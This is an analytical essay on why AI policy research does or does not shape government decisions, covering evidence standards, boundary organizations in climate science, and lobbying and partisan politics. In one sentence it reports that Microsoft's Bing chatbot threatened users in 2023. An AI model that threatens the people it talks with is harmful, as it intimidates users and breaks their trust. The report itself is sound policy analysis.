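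Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Acting early can produce rules that are unnecessary or do not work. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group urged governments to help create the evidence rather than wait for it, by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more about safety, tracking harms after release, and protecting outsiders who probe models in good faith. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommends policies that generate evidence. It counts many kinds of careful analysis as evidence, because the science of testing AI is still immature.

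Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong evidence is dangerous because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to reveal. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Companies that face regulation also pay for much of the research. Some harms are harder to measure than others, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster before it happens. Officials who insist on strong evidence will therefore tend to neglect some risks, however serious they are.

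As a historical warning, Casper and colleagues print two older statements beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress objected to SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 an opponent of climate action called the science too uncertain to justify drastic steps. The paper also criticizes the 2024 article by Bommasani's group for not listing the industry ties of five of its authors. The group's 2025 article did disclose such ties.

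The comparison shows that people can use a demand for evidence to delay action, but not that those who make the demand about AI are doing so. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating them as one camp. The evidence on smoking was also more settled. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, a year before the doctor testified, whereas experts still disagree widely about some of the gravest AI risks, such as losing control of a system.

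Much of the dispute depends on the kind of rule being considered. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which sets procedures developers must follow, such as registering large models or reporting incidents. They accept that uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, since the reports would supply the missing evidence. Bommasani's group wants many of the same disclosures, so the two groups disagree less than their language suggests. They differ more over whether to restrict AI systems while the evidence is still partial.

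The downsides of process rules are also debatable. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", but Reuel and colleagues warn that badly designed registration and disclosure rules could burden research and favor large companies.

### Do officials adopt clear requests?

If irrelevance were the main obstacle, officials should readily act on research that makes a clear request. A list by Casper and colleagues allows a rough test of this. They set out 15 measures that would produce more evidence about AI, such as creating a government AI institute, requiring risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers. They then recorded which ones seven jurisdictions had adopted by February 2025. The counts below exclude measures that were only proposed.

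| Jurisdiction | Adopted in full | Adopted in part |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 |
| China | 3 | 6 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 |
| United States | 1 | 0 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 |

The requests are equally clear everywhere, so clarity cannot explain why the European Union had adopted nine in full and the United States only one, its AI institute. This comparison is a weak test, though, because the AI Act is older than the list, which may have borrowed from it, and the table does not show that research led to any of these measures. The table is also partly out of date. In September 2025, for example, California passed a law that requires large developers to report serious safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns.

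Public comments are a better test, because the agency itself has asked the question. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Other research they cite found at best weak links between what commenters ask for and what final rules contain.

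Relevance still seems to help. About a third of those citations did come with a change. In a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But the best-documented comments do not necessarily have the most influence. In the AI comments, universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did in comments of equal length. Yet studies of federal rulemaking in general find that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence over final rules. Nobody appears to have traced whose comments changed the AI rules.

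Aiming research better is therefore most likely to increase its use where a law already exists and officials are waiting for a method, as with the missing benchmark for watermarks. It can help much less when no office has the power to adopt a proposal, or when officials understand the proposal and have decided against it. Companies also leave some known safety practices unused, and more relevant research would not change that.

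## The view that the link between researchers and officials is missing

On the missing-link view, most research that could answer officials' questions never reaches them because connecting researchers with officials is nobody's job. Researchers publish a paper and start the next one, while officials never see the first or have no reason to trust it. If that is right, the remedy is to fund people and organizations that make the connection year after year, rather than more papers.

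Nearly all the evidence comes from climate and environmental science, where people have tried to build links between researchers and officials for about 30 years, with mixed results. Kirchhoff, Lemos and Dessai (2013), in *Actionable knowledge for environmental decision making*, concluded that decision-makers still used climate science less than expected, and that efforts to reorganize how scientists produce it had not closed the gap. People working on AI governance can therefore draw on environmental policy for a well-developed account of why the link matters and long experience of how hard it is to build.

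### How Cash and colleagues arrived at three attributes

Cash and colleagues use a series of simple cases to explain why information needs salience, credibility and legitimacy. In the simplest, one scientist advises one official. The two work under different rules and care about different things, so unless they talk, the advice will probably lack salience because it answers a question the official does not have. If a second scientist gives conflicting advice, the official has to choose whom to believe, so credibility matters as well. If there is also a second official with different interests, the two officials may disagree about how to frame the problem and which solutions to study. An official whose concerns the scientists ignored can then reject the result as illegitimate, even if it is relevant and sound.

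The researchers compared this framework with real cases by reviewing earlier work, holding workshops with scientists, managers and decision-makers, and doing their own case studies. The best-known version of their argument, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2003, drew on more than 30 cases, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on eruption warnings. Because they developed the framework while studying the cases, the cases are more useful as illustrations of it than as tests.

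Scientists who advise governments have traditionally worried most about credibility, but credibility was not enough for the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a scientific review. Its main audience, the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, had little interest in the questions the assessors chose and largely ignored the result.

Cash and colleagues describe several trade-offs among the three attributes.

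| Step | What it can raise | What it can lower |
|---|---|---|
| Officials help to choose the questions | Salience | Credibility, if politics seems to have biased the science |
| Scientists work apart from officials | Credibility | Salience, because no user shapes the agenda |
| Organizers leave out skeptics and experts outside the mainstream | Credibility | Legitimacy, because some views go unheard |
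| More groups get a say | Legitimacy | Salience, if they reframe the issue in a way that no longer matters to the official |

Plant breeders met the problem in developing countries when they worked in laboratories and greenhouses, fearing that they could no longer standardize their field trials if farmers took part. Their science stayed credible, but the new crops often did not suit local conditions, taste right or store well. An international center for maize and wheat research later began testing ways to breed crops together with farmers. Cash and colleagues described this as an emerging effort whose effects were still unknown.

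Sometimes one step can supply missing knowledge, lead to better questions and make the process fairer, as when scientists from poor countries join an assessment that rich countries dominate. Cash and colleagues admit that they found no formula for balancing these aims. The balance may shift during a project. The US National Assessment of Climate Change, for example, began with regional groups that helped to set the agenda, and left much of the later analysis to experts.

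The trade-off is awkward in AI governance because the companies a rule would cover often know the most about the systems. If a regulator lets them help design a safety test, the test will probably be more relevant, but outsiders may not trust it.

### A water model in Nebraska

The most detailed case concerns the High Plains Aquifer, which supplies water to farms across much of the Great Plains. By the 1990s, signs were growing that farmers were pumping out too much. In southwest Nebraska, farmers, state water managers and a local water district wanted to know what would slow the aquifer's decline. They asked, for example, what would happen if the district capped pumping, or if farmers switched from corn to wheat.

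Scientists from the US Geological Survey contributed the modeling and had their work peer reviewed. University of Nebraska researchers added economics and agronomy, and the district's technicians measured the water in local wells. Together they produced maps and models for comparing the options, through a long collaboration that had begun in the 1970s.

The arrangement depended on the manager of the water district and the county extension agent, a local adviser attached to the state university. A locally elected board could hire and fire the manager, who also had to follow state rules. The agent answered to a local board and to an academic department. Together they translated jargon, settled who would do what, and let the users influence the research questions but not the scientific methods.

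Several water districts in Texas had no such go-betweens. By the late 1990s their managers were ready to limit pumping, but they had no model they could use to find out which limits would work or to persuade local people that limits were worthwhile. The managers then began to build ties with universities and state agencies.

The comparison gives the missing-link view limited support. Nebraska and Texas differ in other ways, including their water laws. Nebraska's relationships produced a usable model, but the case does not establish that the district adopted better rules because of it, or that farmers pumped less water.

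Cash and colleagues draw a similar contrast between two systems for forecasting El Niño, the warming of the Pacific that disrupts weather around the world. In the US-affiliated Pacific islands, a center founded in 1994 held regular meetings with water managers, farmers, emergency officials and the fishing industry. It combined their local data with global models, and could forecast how rainfall would change on one side of an island compared with the other. Local agencies could stop working with the center if its forecasts weren't useful.

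Southern Africa had no equivalent. A research institute in New York did some of the work but struggled as a foreign organization. Farmers got forecasts late and did not know how to interpret them. A go-between can help with both problems, but some farmers might not have been able to act on the forecasts anyway, for instance if they had no money for different seed. More recent projects that supply satellite data on water have tried to avoid being outsiders. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* reports that placing the projects' hubs inside respected regional institutions gave them legitimacy.

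### Useful information that nobody uses

*Narrowing the climate information usability gap* (Lemos, Kirchhoff and Ramprasad, 2012) distinguishes between useful and usable information. Information is useful if scientists think it could help somebody, but usable only if a decision-maker can work it into a decision. Scientists often misjudge what is usable because they don't know how the decision gets made, while users may ignore information that would have helped them. The "usability gap" is the difference between what scientists consider useful and what users can apply, and its size depends on fit, interplay and interaction.

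Fit is how well users think the information suits their needs. They are more likely to use a forecast they consider accurate, credible and relevant, and that arrives on time. Their view of it can change even if the science stays the same. A drought, a new boss or a clearer format may make managers pay attention to a forecast they had dismissed.

Interplay is how compatible new information is with what users already know and do. Many American water managers resisted climate forecasts because they feared criticism if they departed from established practice and something went wrong. Some managers in the US Southwest did not use climate information even when it was built into models of their own water systems, because they relied on familiar routines and documents such as environmental impact statements. In Australia, where water was very short, managers saw more danger in not using climate information,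 because they thought the public would blame them for ignoring a known risk. Fear of blame can therefore encourage or discourage the use of research, depending on what people expect a careful official to do.

Interaction is contact between those who produce information and those who use it. Lemos and colleagues found in earlier case studies that repeated, two-way contact builds trust and corrects mistaken ideas on both sides. Water managers in the Pacific Northwest, for example, had followed the development of climate models for years and trusted the results. Contact also lets scientists learn what users know from experience but have never written down.

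The three factors affect one another, and interaction is the most important remedy because it can improve both fit and interplay. An official at a financial regulator might find a new test for AI systems accurate and timely, but keep using an older procedure that the agency knows how to defend in court. Several meetings with the test's designers might help where a better summary of the test would not, if the designers learned enough about the old procedure to build the test into it.

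Most of the evidence behind this model comes from seasonal forecasts, which cover the coming months. Lemos and colleagues use them as a stand-in for long-term climate projections, whose use few people had studied. The evidence applies even less directly to AI policy. A water manager makes similar decisions every year and soon finds out whether a forecast was right, but a legislature may pass one major AI law in a decade and never learn what would have happened without it.

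Close interaction is also expensive, and there are far more users than scientists. Lemos and colleagues suggest "wholesaling", which means supplying information to agencies or associations that influence many other users, and "retailing", which means tailoring it to local users with similar needs, such as farmers. Scientists can also publish tool kits that users adapt. TeachAI's template for school guidance resembles a tool kit, since any state can copy it. Wyoming used the template word for word, which suggests that a lasting relationship is not always necessary, at least when the decision is simple and similar in many places.

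### A federal program for building links

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and ocean agency, has put these ideas into practice through its Regional Integrated Sciences and Assessments (RISA) program. Each team usually covers two or three states. NOAA's *Climate Program Office FY 2026* (2026), the program's latest call for proposals, describes what a team does. Natural and social scientists, mostly based in the region, choose projects through repeated discussions with local partners such as emergency managers, utilities and city planners. They do the research with these partners, explain the results, and bring the partners together to learn from one another. NOAA strongly encourages each team to have a full-time manager who coordinates this work.

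Great Lakes Integrated Sciences and Assessments (GLISA) is a partnership between the University of Michigan and Michigan State University. It is too small to build a close relationship with every town around the lakes, so it works through "boundary chains", in which several intermediaries link the scientists to the final users.

Suppose a town has to decide how large to make its storm drains. It might ask a local watershed group, which already knows the town's engineers, how much heavier the rain will get. The group would take the question to GLISA, whose climate scientists would supply projections for the area. The group would turn these into something the engineers could use, such as a range of rainfall to plan for, and the town council would choose a size. This way, GLISA could help many towns while needing to know only the watershed group well. But each extra link in the chain is another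 place where information can be changed or not passed on.

GLISA's scientists worked with close partners, but after five years of projects they identified three common problems that slowed the use of climate information: the scientists and their partners used terms differently, some expectations were unrealistic, and the projects brought climate information into planning in a disorderly way. The center found these problems through its link to users, but the link did not prevent them.

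The Pacific Northwest team is an example closer to a government decision. It belonged to the University of Washington's Climate Impacts Group and worked with rural communities and tribes. According to the group's *CIG Update* (2025), the team's work informed Washington State legislation meant to save lives during extreme heat, and helped Idaho farmers cope with drought and coastal tribes respond to rising seas. This is the group's own account, from a letter to supporters after it had lost funding. "Informed" could mean that the research changed a clause in the law, or only that legislators had it available.

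NOAA had ended the team's grant on May 5, 2025, effective immediately, though it was due to run through August 2026. The grant had paid for about a quarter of the Climate Impacts Group's work, and the group eliminated two jobs. NOTUS's *Trump Cuts Funding to Two Centers That Help Prepare Communities* confirmed that a second center had lost its funding, while 11 remained funded. Staff at the centers did not know why NOAA had chosen those two, and many would not comment for fear of being next.

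The administration also planned to spend nearly $100 million less on NOAA's research arm in fiscal 2025 than the $745 million Congress had approved, and to eliminate the research arm the following year, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Trump Administration Cuts $100 Million from NOAA’s Research Arm*. Congress refused to eliminate it. The Northeast-Midwest Institute's *FY 26 Appropriations Report* (2026) shows that, despite a proposal to cut it to zero, the account that includes GLISA's funding rose from $47.9 million to $48.9 million in the final 2026 budget.

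The program has therefore survived, but with funding for shorter periods. Durkin (2021), in *Federal funding extends Great Lakes climate adaptation research and engagement*, reported that GLISA had won $5.4 million for five years, or about $1.1 million a year. NOAA's 2026 call, which covers nine regions including the Great Lakes and the Pacific Northwest, recommends a similar budget of $1 million, but for only one year, ending in August 2027. In October 2026 North Carolina State University announced a one-year award of $1.2 million for a South Atlantic team, according to NCICS's *NOAA Selects NC State to Lead Regional Climate Resilience Program*. The administration has again proposed deep cuts to climate research for 2027, according to Eco-Business' *Fisheries and climate research face deep cuts under Trump budget plan*.

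If lasting relationships make research usable, the length of a grant may matter as much as its size. A team that doesn't know whether it will exist in 18 months can't easily promise a city long-term help. The cuts also suggest that satisfying both scientists and government may not be enough for a boundary organization to survive. The Northwest team said that local partners and congressional staff valued it, but the agency that funded it could still end its grant in a day. An AI policy center with one government funder would face a similar risk.

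### Do relationships raise uptake?

Case studies can show how a relationship might help, but a numerical comparison is needed to tell whether projects with better relationships generally do better. In *Policy Impacts of Ecosystem Services Knowledge*, Posner, McKenzie and Ricketts (2016) made such a comparison for research on ecosystem services, the benefits people get from nature, such as clean water. They scored the impact of cases from around the world in which researchers had produced information about these benefits for a decision, and looked for factors associated with high scores.

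Perceived legitimacy was the best predictor of impact, ahead of credibility and salience. Information was seen as legitimate if people thought it was unbiased and represented many points of view. The finding is uncomfortable for researchers who try to gain influence mainly through better methods. But it is a correlation, and people may look back on a process as fair because it led to a decision they liked.

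Asatani and colleagues, who counted citations by intergovernmental organizations, also identified a small group of "policy-influential scientists" whose work these organizations cite heavily. To see whether these scientists simply worked on more popular subjects, the team compared climate modeling papers matched by topic. Policy documents cited 50.1 percent of the papers by influential scientists and 28.1 percent of the papers by others.

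They also found that influential scientists in climate modeling form a tight network, while those in AI governance are much more scattered. This fits the missing-link view, since an official who knows one leading climate modeler can quickly reach the rest, whereas an official with a question about AI may have to search among lawyers, economists and computer scientists who have never worked together. But the scattered network could result from the field's age and have little to do with how officials treat its research. AI governance is much younger than climate modeling, with less agreement about what belongs in it, and climate scientists have had decades to get to know one another, partly through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

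The gap of 22 percentage points also does not prove that relationships cause uptake. Two papers on the same topic can still differ in quality, timing and the fame of their authors. Officials may have sought out certain scientists because their work was already useful, in which case uptake came before the relationship. The label "policy-influential" reflects success in getting cited, so the strong performance of these scientists' papers is partly to be expected. Some experts also help to write international reports, where they can cite their own and their colleagues' work.

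The less influential scientists' papers had a rate of 28.1 percent, about 40 times the 0.71 percent that Asatani and colleagues found for research in general. If the two figures count the same kinds of document, choosing a topic that international organizations care about made far more difference than being one of the influential scientists. That supports the view that most research fails because it addresses the wrong questions, although scientists may learn which topics matter through relationships.

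A stronger test would follow the same scientists before and after they began to advise officials, or assign contact at random. Lemos (2019) used randomized experiments to study how interaction with scientists affects potential users, and other researchers have used them to test brokering on officials.

### Relationships in AI policy

There is little evidence on AI itself. Oduro and colleagues (2025) examined two cases of AI policy work and concluded that lasting relationships did more for research than "translation", the usual remedy. Translation means turning a finished paper into a short brief in plain language, on the assumption that the research already meets the official's needs and only the wording is wrong. In a lasting relationship, the official can ask for different research, and the researcher can hear about a decision before the choices have narrowed.

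This matches what happened in Nebraska and the Pacific islands, where users helped shape the questions from the start. Two cases can't show how often the approach works in AI policy, or whether a good brief at the right moment would have worked as well for less money.

The states' guidance on AI in schools gives this view some indirect support, since universities, research institutes and think tanks featured less in it than nonprofits, advocacy groups and unions. But it is hard to tell whether the states knew the latter groups better or just found their materials easier to use.

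The medical task force that brought the kidney findings to US health officials was also a go-between. Officials already had reason to trust its specialists, so it did not need to build a decades-long partnership with the department. AI governance has few professional bodies of similar standing.

### Claims of impact that outrun the evidence

Two reviews by researchers who study these links found that claims of impact went further than the evidence supported. Posner and Cvitanovic (2019) reviewed studies of "boundary-spanning", or work across the line between environmental science and policy. Karcher and colleagues (2021) reviewed projects in which scientists and decision-makers exchanged knowledge.

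A project team can easily count its workshops and ask whether participants enjoyed them, but its effect on policy is harder to measure because a change may come years later and have many causes. The team usually writes its own evaluation and may need a good one to win its next grant. Even independent-minded researchers can be close to what they study. Lemos, for example, has helped to lead GLISA, which gives an insider's knowledge of how such a center works but does not replace an outside assessment.

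Some projects have disappointed, including CARISMA, a European effort to support climate policy with research, and the Arizona Water Institute. A funder can't judge from a few prominent successes how common such disappointments are, and would need to know what happened to every project that started, including those nobody chose for a case study.

Even usable information can go unused. *Re-balancing climate services to inform climate-resilient planning*, which draws on work in sub-Saharan Africa, points out that researchers have paid more attention to making information useful and usable than to what determines whether people use it. A planner may understand a flood projection, trust it and have it in the right format, but lack the money or authority to move a road, which better contact with scientists won't provide.

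Officials can get bad advice even when they have close links to researchers. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the committee that assessed Canada's Atlantic fish stocks worked within the fisheries department, so its scientists had a direct link to officials. Its assessments of northern cod relied on catches by large offshore boats, which suggested the stock was healthy. Fishermen working near the shore were catching fewer fish, but the committee had no way to include their observations, and many of these fishermen thought politics had influenced it. The stock then collapsed. Cash and colleagues note that a close relationship with scientists tends to make officials trust the advice more, but others may trust it less. The department later opened its assessments to more people, and early interviews suggested that this had made the assessments more credible.

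A government AI institute could have the same problem if it depends on companies for access to their models. It might have influence with ministers and excellent relations with the companies, yet hear little from the people the models affect. Officials would then have a strong link to researchers, but most of the evidence they received would come from the companies.

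## The view that politics and organised interests decide

Closer links between researchers and officials will not help much if officials already know what researchers recommend and have stronger reasons to do something else. On this view, officials use research when it suits people who hold power, or when its supporters have built enough power of their own.

Two advocates of government action on catastrophic AI risks have made this case about AI at length. Jason Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied the US Congress, and made his argument in a series of essays in 2025. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs ministers and international bodies, and published his version in 2026. Both would gain if donors moved money from research to advocacy. Green-Lowe's series opened with an appeal to fund his own organization, and Segerie tells readers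 to discount his claims because of his position.

### Why good ideas might need advocates

Green-Lowe begins by distinguishing technical ideas from political ones. An engineer who finds a cheap way to make AI more reliable can expect companies to adopt it, because they want reliable products. A rule that delays the release of a profitable model costs the company money, so the company will fight it. More research won't end that conflict, since everyone involved already understands that a company keeps most of the gains from an early release while the public bears much of the risk.

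He writes the value of AI governance work as Q × P, where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the advocacy behind them. If P is close to zero, improving Q achieves almost nothing. By his count, US AI governance has 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates. If quality and power each rose in proportion to staff, the product would be about 11,300. Splitting the same people evenly between the two roles would raise it by 48 percent, to about 16,700. The calculation only illustrates the reasoning, because real returns are not proportional to staff and one good paper can serve every advocate.

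Ideas that nobody opposes still have to compete for attention. Green-Lowe imagines a congressional staffer who works 3,000 hours a year on six policy areas, or 500 hours on each. If AI is one of 20 topics in an area, it gets 25 hours, and if there are 25 AI proposals, each gets one hour. After interruptions, the staffer might spend 20 or 30 minutes a year on each. A long paper will therefore go unread unless somebody explains the idea in person, shows who supports it and persuades the office that it could pass.

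Green-Lowe worries about a glut of "orphaned" ideas, which experts have studied thoroughly but nobody advocates for. He thinks most AI governance papers are too many steps removed from any decision. A paper that sorts risks into categories might help someone comment on a proposal, which might help someone else draft a bill, which an advocate might then take to a legislator. With so few advocates, this process usually stops before it reaches a legislator.

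Segerie puts more weight on safety practices that companies and governments already know about. The nonprofit SaferAI rates how well AI companies manage risk, and when he wrote, Anthropic had the top score, at 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all its rivals would have scored 59 percent, so companies could have improved a good deal without new research. He also cites the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which can stop people from obtaining the parts of a dangerous pathogen. Experts had recommended screening for years, and the White House endorsed it in its 2025 AI Action Plan, but it was still not mandatory in mid-2026.

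Segerie blames a lack of political will, which he traces to how few senior officials have ever had a serious conversation about the gravest risks. By mid-2026 about 40 members of Congress, or 7 percent, had publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over AI systems. Like the missing-link view, his explanation concerns contact between experts and officials, but he does not expect one conversation to do much. He wants many independent people to repeat the same message until officials treat the problem as a priority.

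### How Green-Lowe made the count

Green-Lowe used organizations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to count researchers and advocates. He counted people with titles such as "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people with titles such as "government relations associate" or "communications director" as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He included only people who seemed to favor some active form of AI governance, which ruled out most company lobbyists. He also left out government employees, most professors and technical AI safety researchers.

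He counted 3.6 researchers for every advocate, but other reasonable choices about whom to include would change the ratio. He excluded the ten employees of his own organization because he expected it to run out of money. If all ten counted as advocates, the ratio would fall to 3.1. He also excluded researchers based in Britain, even though much of their work applies to US policy. Adding the 64 he lists at three British organizations would instead raise the ratio to 4.8.

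Job titles are a rough guide to what people do, since a think tank fellow may spend much of the week briefing congressional staff. Green-Lowe allows for this by supposing that every researcher spends a tenth of their time on advocacy and is half as effective at it as an advocate, which still leaves almost three researchers per advocate. He has not published the list, so outsiders can't check how he classified people. The count is probably good enough to show that researchers outnumber advocates, but it doesn't show what the ratio should be. Green-Lowe argues that point by analogy, for example to a building site with more surveyors than carpenters. The ratio in a field where advocates had won new laws would be more persuasive.

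One of Segerie's counts depends heavily on the method used. CeSIA searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI for exact phrases and found that fewer than 1 percent mentioned existential risks. A reader then used a language model to check each submission and found that 108, or 7 percent, raised loss of control or similar concerns. Segerie replied that only about ten of these discussed human extinction or disempowerment. Both numbers can be right, but judging by the larger one, officials hear about the problem more often than he first implied.

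### Who gets the meetings

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to capture the agencies that regulate them. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) explains that a few firms with a great deal at stake have stronger reasons to influence a rule than millions of consumers who each have a little at stake. Capture need not involve corruption, because firms know more than the regulator, hire its former staff and help to set its agenda.

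Records of lobbying meetings give some idea of how this works in AI policy. The European Commission's senior officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, while the EU was negotiating the final text of the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) reports that 84 of these were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics or research institutes. Google alone had ten. Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI that year, two-thirds of them with industry, up from 56 percent in the previous four years.

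Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, but its method is fairly transparent. For the Parliament, it used every registered meeting whose description mentioned AI and classified the lobbyists from public information. The group's more recent figures for the Commission look similar, though they cover climate and industrial policy rather than AI. Across 16 Commission departments, 90 percent of lobbying meetings involved corporate interests and 8 percent involved civil society (Euronews, 2026). The industry commissioner's office held 131 meetings in a year, compared with 20 for the office of the commissioner for a clean and competitive transition.

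Meetings with senior officials are only one way to reach the Commission. The civil servants who draft the text may talk to researchers more often, but outsiders have had little information about these contacts. Kergueno's *New data, more corporate access?* (2025) explains that Integrity Watch EU, a lobbying database, added meetings with the Commission's management-level staff only in April 2025. The Commission also chose independent experts, many of them academics, to chair the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers models such as those behind ChatGPT. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* nevertheless argues that the Commission sidelined civil society in the drafting, and describes a private meeting between Google and the Commission in January 2025.

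It is harder to tell what the companies gained from their access. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta sent to governments during the negotiations, so some of their requests can be compared with the law.

| What companies wanted | What the AI Act says |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models not treated as high-risk by default | They are not |
| No required role for independent experts in checking models | Developers may test models internally |
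| No reporting on environmental impact, or a focus on energy efficiency | Developers must document energy use |
| No duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Developers must publish a summary of their training content |
| Transparency rules that cover images, audio and video but not text | The rules cover text as well |

The companies got only some of what they asked for. Some governments wanted some of the same changes, particularly France, which hoped to build up the French AI developer Mistral. Meeting counts cannot separate the companies' influence from that of a government that agreed with them for its own reasons.

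### Lobbying and election money

The technology industry's declared spending on lobbying the EU rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. By then the industry employed the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists in Brussels, more than the Parliament's 720 members. In Washington, Green-Lowe counted a combined 299 federal lobbyists for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI in 2024, more than five times the number of AI governance advocates he counted. Most of these lobbyists, however, also work on matters such as privacy, copyright and electricity. Meta alone spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025.

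AI companies and their investors have also begun to spend heavily on elections. The political action committee Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on the safety of advanced AI models. Bores lost a close Democratic primary for Congress in 2026. His loss fits the view that money decides, but candidates lose primaries for many reasons. AI companies also disagree about regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

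Well-funded interests don't always get what they want. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, even though major technology companies wanted the moratorium. But in December President Trump pursued the same goal by executive order, directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The Senate vote alone is therefore an incomplete measure of the industry's influence.

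### Whose comments shaped the AI Action Plan

Public consultations leave a written record of what each group asked for. In early 2025 the White House asked what its AI Action Plan should contain, and NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses.

In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) used software to identify the main topics in the responses and the finished plan. Individuals wrote mostly about how AI would affect people's lives, while other groups were more concerned with how to develop it. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development.

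*AI in every home*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, analyzes the 755 responses from organizations. The White House adopted their common requests for education and training in AI, investment in energy and data centers, and cooperation between government and business. It left out other common requests, for guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who responded had raised copyright.

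Some of the plan's priorities came from neither industry nor the public. Only a few organizations had complained about "woke AI", but the White House made it a leading issue. It also went further than most commenters did on semiconductor manufacturing and the military's role in AI. Just Security lists federal preemption of state AI laws among the main themes in organizations' submissions. The White House did what it could on this without Congress by telling agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award certain funds.

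A plan can match an industry's wishes without the industry having caused it, since an administration that already wanted fast AI development might have written much the same plan if no company had commented. Whether or not companies influenced the plan, political priorities would explain it better than the evidence commenters supplied.

Some scholars worry about "information capture", in which companies gain control of a rule by overwhelming the regulator with technical material. Business comments on federal AI proposals cite few sources, which counts against this explanation, so any influence businesses have over those rules probably comes from somewhere else. Tran and colleagues did find that trade associations cite legal sources at about three times the rate of individual firms. Agencies often cite comments without acting on them. Research described by Tran and colleagues suggests that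 they do this to help build a record that will stand up in court, so a citation in a federal rule may mean that the agency was preparing to be sued.

Three earlier consultations on AI suggest that researchers can dominate a process and still change little. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared the three, which were held in the United States, Australia and Colombia.

In Colombia, academics made up 58 percent of the 73 respondents and the private sector 25 percent. The science ministry published the final version of its AI roadmap six days after comments closed and kept the draft's structure and content. It told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analyzed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones, but it did not identify any changes in the document.

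The US consultation dealt with models that anyone can download and modify. It drew 326 comments, 74 percent from individuals. The agency's report advised against restricting such models for the time being, in line with the anonymous commenters who strongly favored open systems, but it did not show how the comments had affected its conclusions. Australia did the most to respond. It held 12 events, explained what it had heard and set up a temporary expert group. Aaronson and Moreno still concluded that none of the three governments had really changed its policies because of the comments.

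Industry does not dominate every consultation. When California's expert working group on advanced AI asked for feedback on its draft in 2025, academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the more than 60 submissions, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

### When the science is settled

Officials who hold back on AI can reasonably say that the evidence is incomplete. Climate policy can show what happens when that excuse is much weaker.

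In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then had to decide whether they endanger public health or welfare. By December its staff had concluded that they do, and emailed their conclusion to the White House. The *New York Times* reported the following year that officials there had refused to open the email. The EPA issued its "endangerment finding" in December 2009, after a new president had taken office. The finding became the legal basis for limits on emissions from vehicles and power plants, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2012.

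In July 2025 the EPA proposed to rescind its 2009 finding on greenhouse gases. It drew partly on a report that the Energy Department had commissioned from five researchers known for doubting mainstream climate projections. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine responded in September that the finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger. The EPA rescinded it anyway in February 2026, along with the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Health and environmental groups sued within days, and whether the repeal lasts depends on the courts.

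A better link between scientists and officials would not have helped in 2007, because the scientific work came from inside the government and the White House knew what the email contained. The evidence did not reverse between 2007 and 2009, or between 2009 and 2026, but the party in power changed both times.

The science still had some effect. It supported regulation for 16 years, including under one earlier administration hostile to climate rules. In its final decision, the EPA relied mainly on a new reading of the Clean Air Act rather than on the claim that greenhouse gases are harmless, perhaps because that claim would have been hard to defend in court. Settled evidence may limit the reasons a government can give for a decision more than it limits the decision itself.

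Party politics also affects which research people in Washington use. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, examined documents from congressional committees and think tanks. Democratic-controlled committees were about 1.8 times as likely to cite science as Republican-controlled ones, and left-leaning think tanks were about five times as likely as right-leaning ones. Only 5 percent of the cited papers were cited by both sides, according to Tran and colleagues. Some of that separation is inevitable, because a paper cited only once cannot be cited by both sides. But the figure suggests that a researcher well known to one party's staff may be unknown to the other's.

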